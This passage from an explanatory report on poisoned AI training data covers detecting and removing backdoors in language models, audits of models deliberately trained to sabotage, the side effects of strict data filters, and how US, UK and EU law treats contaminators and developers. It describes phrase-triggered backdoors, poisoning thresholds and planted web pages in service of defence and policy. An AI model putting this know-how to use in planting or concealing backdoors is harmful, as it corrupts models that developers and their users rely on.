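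Developers have some reason to keep such details private, since an attacker could study them, although Graf's team gained no significant advantage from access to a public set of filters. A developer could at least publish how often its filters caught text that its own staff planted as a test.

Anthropic is more forthcoming in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, writing that it has measures against data poisoning and other sabotage of training but cannot definitively rule them out. It expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch" because they affect behaviour only in narrow circumstances that its tests may never reproduce.

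Anthropic has also tested auditing methods on models that it deliberately gave bad behaviour. An automated audit identified the behaviour in seven of ten models instructed to act oddly. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two normal ones. However, the three sabotage models were not trained to conceal their behaviour, and Anthropic worked hard to hide the behaviour in only one of its main exercises. The results are good evidence that audits can detect broad misbehaviour, but weaker evidence that they can detect a backdoor triggered by one phrase.

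### Repairing a model

A developer that finds planted behaviour can try further training on clean data, which slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor described earlier. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that one version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Early progress therefore doesn't reliably predict how long the training will take, and a developer that relied on it could easily stop too soon.

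Another method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which the method improved backdoor removal even though the trigger was unknown. This is useful because a developer that suspects a backdoor often won't know what sets it off.

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model into what it would have been without certain documents, at much less expense than retraining it. Planted text is a severe test of this, because a model can stop reciting a document and still show the behaviour it learned from it. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "unlearning" too freely, and cites a 2025 study in which Pawelczyk and colleagues gave several unlearning methods the exact poisoned examples to remove. The methods often failed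 to remove the behaviour, across different attacks and models. In practice, a developer would also have to find the examples first, which may be harder than removing their effects.

Since repair is so unreliable, it is tempting to make the filters before training as strict as possible.

### What strict filters would remove

Strict filters also remove text that nobody planted, and they remove more from some groups of writers than from others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a training collection that Google made from Common Crawl by discarding, among other things, every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Although nobody had set out to exclude particular groups, this word filter removed about 42% of the pages that a classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those it identified as Hispanic-aligned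 English, but only about 6% of those in white American English. Gururangan and colleagues also found that their quality filter gave higher scores to student newspapers from high schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas.

Graf and colleagues think it may be easier to saturate a language with planted text if it has little text online, so developers have more reason to filter such a language strictly. But developers also have less text to spare. A rule that removes one page in ten would hardly affect an English model but could noticeably weaken a model of a language with only a few thousand websites.

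No one seems to have published a measurement of how much satire or political dissent these filters remove. Ordinary quality filters probably let much satire through, because it often reads like a well-edited news report. A filter that checked facts would be more likely to remove it.

Filters based on a publisher's reputation are a greater danger to dissent. Where the government controls the press, the publishers with certificates and long records are mostly the government's own. Their critics may write anonymously, on new sites that change address whenever the authorities block them. A developer that trusted only established publishers would keep the large amount of propaganda that Waight and colleagues found and discard the writing that contradicts it.

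Giving doubtful pages less weight is often better than deleting them. If a developer kept a random one in ten of the pages it found suspicious, a contaminator who had placed 250 such pages would get about 25 into the training data, well below the 100 that failed to install a backdoor in the experiments with gibberish. A dissident's blog flagged as suspicious would also lose most of its pages, but the model would still learn something from it. This approach would be less effective against a campaign with millions of pages, where a blocklist works better. A developer could publish its blocklist so that the owners of sites listed by mistake can find out and object.

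## What the law says about contaminators, developers and deployers

Filters cannot reliably keep planted text out of training data, so developers and the people the text harms may turn to the courts. There seems to be no reported prosecution or civil suit over planted training data. In the nearest case, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern in November 2024 for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of tampering with code to disrupt its model training.

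Lawyers have to apply statutes written to govern hackers, liars, advertisers and manufacturers. A statute or an authoritative court decision settles some points. Others rest on arguments that no court has tested, and a few answers are guesses.

### Intentional damage to a computer

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. One of its offences, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A), doesn't require breaking into a computer. It covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). The Ninth Circuit's *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, lists what prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

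A developer's servers plainly meet the "protected computer" requirement, because the definition includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. In practice, that covers nearly every computer with an internet connection.

The transmission can consist of "information", so ordinary prose may qualify as well as software. Courts have also read "transmission" broadly. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which the term covered a radio signal that jammed police and emergency dispatchers. The defendant must act knowingly. This excludes a blogger who never thought about crawlers, but not Tolvane, which wrote its article for crawlers.

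The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, applied this definition to a published experiment in which poisoned medical data changed the recommended doses for a tenth of patients by 359%. They thought such an attack could plausibly violate the Act, since a prosecutor could describe the poisoned examples as code that damaged the model. They were less sure about open-ended systems such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Within a day of its release in 2016, users had taught it to make racist remarks. It is hard to say when harmless input to such a system becomes malicious, or when the system counts as damaged.

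Two years later, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues were more confident in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020). They call poisoning a *prima facie* violation, meaning that the facts would support a charge unless the defendant rebutted it. They reason that poisoned inputs are probably "code" or "commands", and that corrupting a model impairs its integrity.

This argument works well for a backdoor, which makes a program do something its developer never intended, but less well for a shifted preference. A model that now favours Tolvane's secateurs may do as well as before on every test, and nobody can say which secateurs it would have recommended had it not been impaired.

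The 2020 paper also gives a reason to exclude contamination that works through retrieval. It concludes that evasion attacks, in which someone alters a query so that a system gives the wrong answer, cause no damage because they only trick the system. Similarly, a planted page that a chatbot reads while answering produces a wrong answer without changing the model. If a court accepted the comparison, the offence would not cover the rabies story, the hot-dog hoax or, as far as anyone has reported, the peptide campaign.

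Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended to cause damage, not just to publish the material. A related offence, § 1030(a)(5)(B), covers reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. A person who posts a careless joke on a forum has neither intended damage nor accessed a computer without authorisation. The organisers of Poison Fountain would find it harder to deny that they intended damage, because they state that aim on their website. The Act also punishes attempts, so a prosecutor would not have to show that Poison Fountain's faulty code had made any model worse.

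The maximum sentence is usually ten years if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as physical injury, a threat to public health or losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Otherwise it is one year. Losses include the reasonable cost of investigating the damage and restoring the system, so auditing a single large model would probably push a developer's losses past $5,000 quickly.

Victims can also sue over most of the same harms. They have two years from the act or from the discovery of the damage. The discovery date matters here because planted text may sit in an archive for months before anyone trains a model on it.

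The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for research. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. A researcher who plants a harmless falsehood to test a commercial model therefore relies partly on the developer choosing not to sue.

### The crawler came to the page

In their 2020 analysis, Siva Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker is a legitimate user of a paid service who has accepted its terms and sends it data. Tolvane could object that it sends nothing to OpenAI, because OpenAI's crawler fetches the article.

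This objection is fairly weak as an argument about transmission. Someone who puts a virus on a website also waits for victims to fetch it, and few people would deny that he caused its transmission. The objection is somewhat stronger if Common Crawl added the page to its own archive and a developer downloaded the archive a year later, because more people's decisions lie between the author and the model.

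The argument is much stronger when it is about authorisation. Calo and colleagues imagine a financial company that invites the public to rate pictures of behaviour as risky or cautious, then trains a credit-scoring model on the ratings. Some teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders and rate them all as cautious. One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults.

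They could be seen as having planted a Trojan horse in the model or as having followed the company's badly designed rules. Calo and colleagues compare them to John Kane, who discovered a sequence of buttons that made a video poker machine pay out. The paper reports that a federal court refused to apply the Act to him because he had not circumvented any security. A developer that crawls the open web has even looser rules than the credit company, because it accepts text from people who have never heard of the developer.

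A prosecutor could answer that accepting messages does not mean accepting harm. Courts have applied the Act to people who sent so many emails that the recipient's system stopped working properly, even though email accounts exist to receive email. Kane's case also depended on whether he had exceeded his permitted access, which is not an element of the damage offence.

A flood of messages disrupts a server whatever the messages contain, whereas a web page affects a model only if its developer chooses to train on it. That difference seems important and gives someone who publishes ordinary text on their own site a good defence, though no court has ruled on it.

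The defence does not help an insider, because the damage offence applies equally to people with and without permission to use a system. A contractor who hides a backdoor in post-training data could therefore be guilty even though the developer hired him to write examples. Someone who uploads a secretly backdoored model for others to download could also be guilty, because the people who download it have not agreed to the backdoor.

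### Breaking in is a different offence

Other parts of the Act punish access to a computer rather than damage to it. Section 1030(a)(2) covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that this includes some prompt injection, in which users design prompts to get around a chatbot's restrictions, for example to obtain malicious code.

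Kilovaty relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. The test is whether the gate to that part of the system is open or closed. Kilovaty compares a chatbot's restrictions to a closed gate, though he accepts that a court might see them as only a speed bump.

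A contaminator who publishes a web page bypasses no access restriction and obtains no information, so Kilovaty's argument does not apply. *Van Buren* does not protect contaminators either, because the Supreme Court was interpreting the access offence and left the damage offence unchanged. The decision did largely rule out treating poisoning as unauthorised access, which Siva Kumar and colleagues had thought possible in the parts of the country where courts read the phrase broadly. Proskauer's *Van Buren decision* reports that a federal appeals court in 2025 also refused to apply the Act to breaches of workplace computer rules.

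The narrow reading of unauthorized access mostly helps developers. Proskauer's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* notes that the Ninth Circuit, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, held that the Act's phrase "without authorization" does not apply to public websites. An artist is therefore unlikely to succeed in using the Act against a developer that copied pictures from her public page.

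### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader than the American offence because it covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer's operation, as well as those who intend to. It also covers impairing the reliability of data, and it treats causing an act the same as doing it. The maximum sentence is ten years.

English courts consider someone reckless if they are aware of a risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances they know about, to take it. The risk has to be the one named in the offence. A person who posts an invented cure for rabies on r/poisonai may be reckless about the health of anyone who believes it, but under section 3 a prosecutor would have to show that they were reckless about impairing a program or data.

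The prosecutor would also have to show that the act was unauthorised and that the defendant knew this. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. A judge dismissed the charge because an email server exists to receive emails, but the High Court held that the company's implied consent to receive emails did not cover emails sent to disrupt its system.

A developer could make the same argument about its crawler, which is meant to collect pages for training, not pages written to spoil that training. The defence would answer that Lennon sent his emails directly to the company's server, while a contaminator only publishes a page that a crawler may later collect. The British statute seems to fit deliberate sabotage better, but it is uncertain whether it covers a public web page.

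### Contracts, lies and hidden advertising

Laws about deceiving people are easier to apply, because they do not depend on what happened inside a computer.

Contract law has a limited role. In their defence of data poisoning, which Stuff republished, Tanner and her co-authors write that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. But terms bind only people who have accepted them, and someone can publish a web page without opening an account with OpenAI. The peptide sellers did accept Reddit's terms, so Reddit can close their accounts, though it would have to prove a loss to recover much money.

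Defamation law covers the lie about Harrick's secateurs. In the United States, Harrick would have to show that Edwin Marsh made a false factual claim that harmed its reputation, and that he was at least negligent about whether it was true. A public figure must show that the author knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a standard called "actual malice". Marsh could also be liable when others repeat the claim, if he could have expected them to. But the time limit for suing is often only one or two years and generally starts with the original post, so it may be nearly over before a model repeats the claim.

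Covert marketing is illegal in many countries whether or not a chatbot repeats it. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits fake reviews and testimonials, with penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. The EU prohibits traders from posing as consumers. The UK has a similar ban, and since April 2025 its competition authority has been able to fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking it.

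China is moving in the same direction. Li Fumin, a Chinese academic quoted in GMT8 Press' *Expert* (2026), calls paid attempts to influence AI recommendations a new form of unfair competition and covert marketing, though this is an opinion, not a ruling. In May, eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) described a case about fake online reviews as a sign that the country is clarifying the limits on commercial uses of generative AI.

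Serious cases may also amount to wire fraud, a US federal crime. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) lists its elements as a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would deprive the victim of money or property. The offence does not apply to someone who plants propaganda or a joke, because they are not trying to get anyone's money or property.

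Xiao and colleagues point out that in computing research the deceived party is often a machine. Prosecutors treated deceiving a machine as fraud in the case of Aaron Swartz, an activist who disguised his computer's address while downloading articles from the academic archive JSTOR, but he died before trial. A case against the peptide sellers need not depend on whether a machine can be defrauded, because their posts also deceived people who might buy the product. The sellers also could not defend themselves by saying that the product was worth the price, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that getting someone's money through a material lie can be fraud even if the scheme was not meant to leave that person worse off.

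### Satire and the reasonable reader

In the United States, the First Amendment protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. Fraud and defamation remain punishable, but a statement does not lose protection just because it is false.

Satire has further protection. In 1983 *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury found that nobody could reasonably have taken it as fact, but awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1988, holding that a public figure cannot recover such damages without showing a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

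A parodist does not have to label the joke. In 2019 a federal appeals court considered the case of Anthony Novak, whom police in Ohio had arrested for running a parody of their Facebook page. The judges wrote that the test is what a reasonable reader would think, not "the most gullible person on Facebook". When Novak later appealed to the Supreme Court, The Onion filed a brief supporting him, which argued that parody works by briefly fooling readers and that a warning would spoil it. The Court declined to hear the case.

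These decisions assume that the joke's audience is human. A member of r/poisonai could say that any reasonable visitor to the forum would see the joke, and that a crawler is not a reader. Someone who relied on a chatbot's summary could reply that the author expected a chatbot to remove the signs that the post was a joke, so the summary's readers were the real audience.

No court has decided between these arguments. Judges would probably start with the post as its author published it, which favours the forum. But the outcome might well change if there were proof that the author had planned for patients to receive a false medical claim without its context, because a satire defence would then rest on clues the author never meant patients to see.

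Charging such an author under a computer crime statute would still raise a First Amendment issue. Xiao and colleagues note that courts generally allow laws of general application to be enforced against journalists and researchers. However, a page of prose damages a model only through what the model learns from its words, so the defence would argue that the charge punishes speech for its content.

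### Self-help against scraping

Self-help in law means protecting a right without first going to court. A landowner may build a fence or use reasonable force to remove a trespasser. The limits are strict, especially for traps. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages for a thief shot in the leg by a shotgun that the owners had rigged in an empty farmhouse. Nightshade injures nobody, but like the shotgun, it takes effect without its user knowing who took the image or why.

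Bick, in Law Journal Newsletters, calls poisoning AI a "novel legal self-help technique", but no court appears to have recognised a right to damage a model in response to scraping. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for self-defence. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims of hacking take some action against their attackers' computers, but neither passed.

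An artist may not need a special right of self-help to use Glaze, which only makes her own pictures harder to imitate and which no obvious law forbids. She would need that right only if applying such a tool to her own pictures would otherwise be unlawful, as it might be with Nightshade.

The usual remedy is to sue the developer. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists possible claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract, computer fraud and violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which among other things prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Scraping is not in itself illegal in the United States, so the outcome depends on how the developer collected and used the work.

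Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, argues for making contract claims easier. He says that if a site's terms prohibit training and a bot copies the page containing those terms, the bot's operator has actual notice of them and should be bound. He would exempt non-profit organisations that mainly do scientific research. However, federal copyright law can override contracts that try to control the copying of public material. Partly for that reason, a California judge in 2024 dismissed scraping claims by X (formerly Twitter) against the data company Bright Data.

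An artist's refusal has more legal force in the EU. Copyright owners there can reserve their rights against commercial text and data mining in a machine-readable form, though which forms count is still disputed. Providers of general-purpose AI models must have a policy for respecting those reservations. An artist who can legally enforce her refusal has less reason to ask a court to accept sabotage.

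### What EU law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that explicitly mention data poisoning. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It does not require those measures to succeed, and filters often miss planted text.

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in certain medical devices. A chatbot that recommends secateurs is not high-risk. The pharmacy chatbot in the merrowleaf story could be high-risk only if its intended purpose made it a medical device that needed outside assessment.

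The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers have to document where their training data came from, how they cleaned and filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources. Regulators can ask to see this documentation. It would make it harder for a developer to claim that it had never considered planted text, though it would not keep such text out.

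The public sees less. Providers must publish a summary of their training content. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks larger companies to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. A gardening site with one planted article would almost certainly not appear on the list.

Providers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' cybersecurity. None of these duties mentions planted web text. A campaign that distorted a widely used model's answers about an election might count as a systemic risk, but that is a guess about how regulators would read the law.

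Companies that offer agents may have to comply with several laws at once. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists the EU's AI Act, Cyber Resilience Act, data protection law, and cybersecurity rules for essential services and finance. If a backdoor caused a bank's agent to run an attacker's program, the bank might have to answer to more than one regulator.

### Compensation for injuries

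The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a more direct remedy because it treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older rules still govern earlier products.

Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm. If the woman who stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets had a valid claim against the developer, the developer would have to compensate her in full and could then try to recover money from the man who planted the merrowleaf posts. Courts may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. That could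 help people who cannot trace an answer to a training document.

It is unclear whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product.

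A chatbot's manufacturer would cite that decision. The claimant could reply that a newspaper merely carries advice, whereas a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers. The distinction seems reasonable, but no court has yet had to rule on it under the new directive.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not lost sales or reputation, so Harrick could not use it. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects many of the small developers that cannot vet their training data thoroughly.

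The United States has no equivalent federal law, although Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* describes a Senate bill that would apply product liability standards to AI tools. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not let users sue over negligently designed software.

### False statements in AI answers

A Munich court held in June 2026 that Google is directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. The feature had wrongly linked two local publishing companies to subscription traps and fraud, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Google argued that it had not adopted third parties' content as its own. The judges disagreed because the overview evaluated search results and restated them in new words, which made it Google's own statement.

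The court also rejected the argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Security Management reports that the court denied the overview free-speech protection because an algorithm produced it. Google said it would appeal, so the decision is not final.

An American court had given more weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's disclaimers and what he already knew, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor damages.

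Other claims have gone further. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused in July to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements that Google's AI made about him. At that stage a court asks only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge left the new legal questions open, including Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model. Starbuck said he learned this from the chatbot itself, which is not strong evidence.

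The clearest account of financial harm comes from Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, though the state had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land counts the case among at least six AI defamation suits filed in the United States over two years.

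None of these cases, as reported, involved planted text. If someone had planted the claim, Google could point to a page that actually made it. That would help little under the Munich court's reasoning, which makes Google responsible for its own restatement. In the United States, the page might help show that Google had not been negligent, though less so as contamination becomes better known. Google would also find it harder to plead ignorance once a victim had told it that the claim was false.

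Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most liability for information that someone else provides. It covers Reddit when peptide sellers post there, but it is unsettled whether it covers a chatbot that rewrites the posts. The argument for protection is strongest when the chatbot quotes a post and links to it, and weakest when it combines several sources into a statement that appears in none of them. A company could therefore be better protected when its chatbot repeats a planted lie word for word than when the chatbot weighs the lie against other evidence.

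Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, find that American AI lawsuits first targeted developers but increasingly target deployers, the organisations that use AI tools. An injured customer can usually identify the deployer more easily than whoever planted a post.

### An artist, a forum member and a marketer

The table applies these laws to an artist who posts pictures treated with Nightshade on her own site, a member of r/poisonai, and a seller who poses as a satisfied customer on a forum.

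| Law | Artist | Forum member | Covert marketer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer damage offence | Argument: probably no offence, because the developer chose to copy and use the picture | Argument: no damage if a chatbot only retrieved the post; a charge of attempt is conceivable | Argument: no damage if a chatbot only retrieved the post |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Guess: unlikely to apply | Guess: possible if the aim was to impair a model | Guess: unlikely, since the seller wants the chatbot to work |
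| Fraud and consumer law | Settled: no offence, because no customer is deceived | Settled: no offence, because nothing is for sale | Settled: illegal in the US, EU and UK |
| Defamation | Settled: no claim about anybody | Argument: depends on whose understanding of the joke counts | Settled: liable for harmful false claims about a named rival |
| Defence available | Argument: self-help, which no court has tested | Settled: satire is protected if reasonable readers would recognise it | Settled: no speech protection for fraudulent advertising |

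The artist's intention is a limited advantage, because she expects crawlers to copy the picture and hopes that a model trained on it will get worse. A prosecutor might therefore be able to prove both transmission and intent. Her best argument is that nobody needs a developer's authorisation to decide what to show on their own website. A label such as "treated with Nightshade" would strengthen this argument, because a developer that reads it and trains on the picture anyway has arguably accepted the risk. Her position would be much weaker if she sold treated pictures to a company that had asked for clean training data.

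The forum member would probably face little legal risk for a story about the vice president dying of rabies. Courts have traditionally held that a false report of someone's death is not defamatory, because dying is no disgrace. A claim that he had bitten the president could harm his reputation, but the Supreme Court protected a much crueller joke in *Hustler*. A false medical claim would be riskier for its author, who might face a civil suit for negligence if it injured someone.

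The marketer has the weakest legal position, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Posing as a customer was illegal before chatbots existed, so a regulator could act on the forum posts alone, though it would still have to find out who paid for them.
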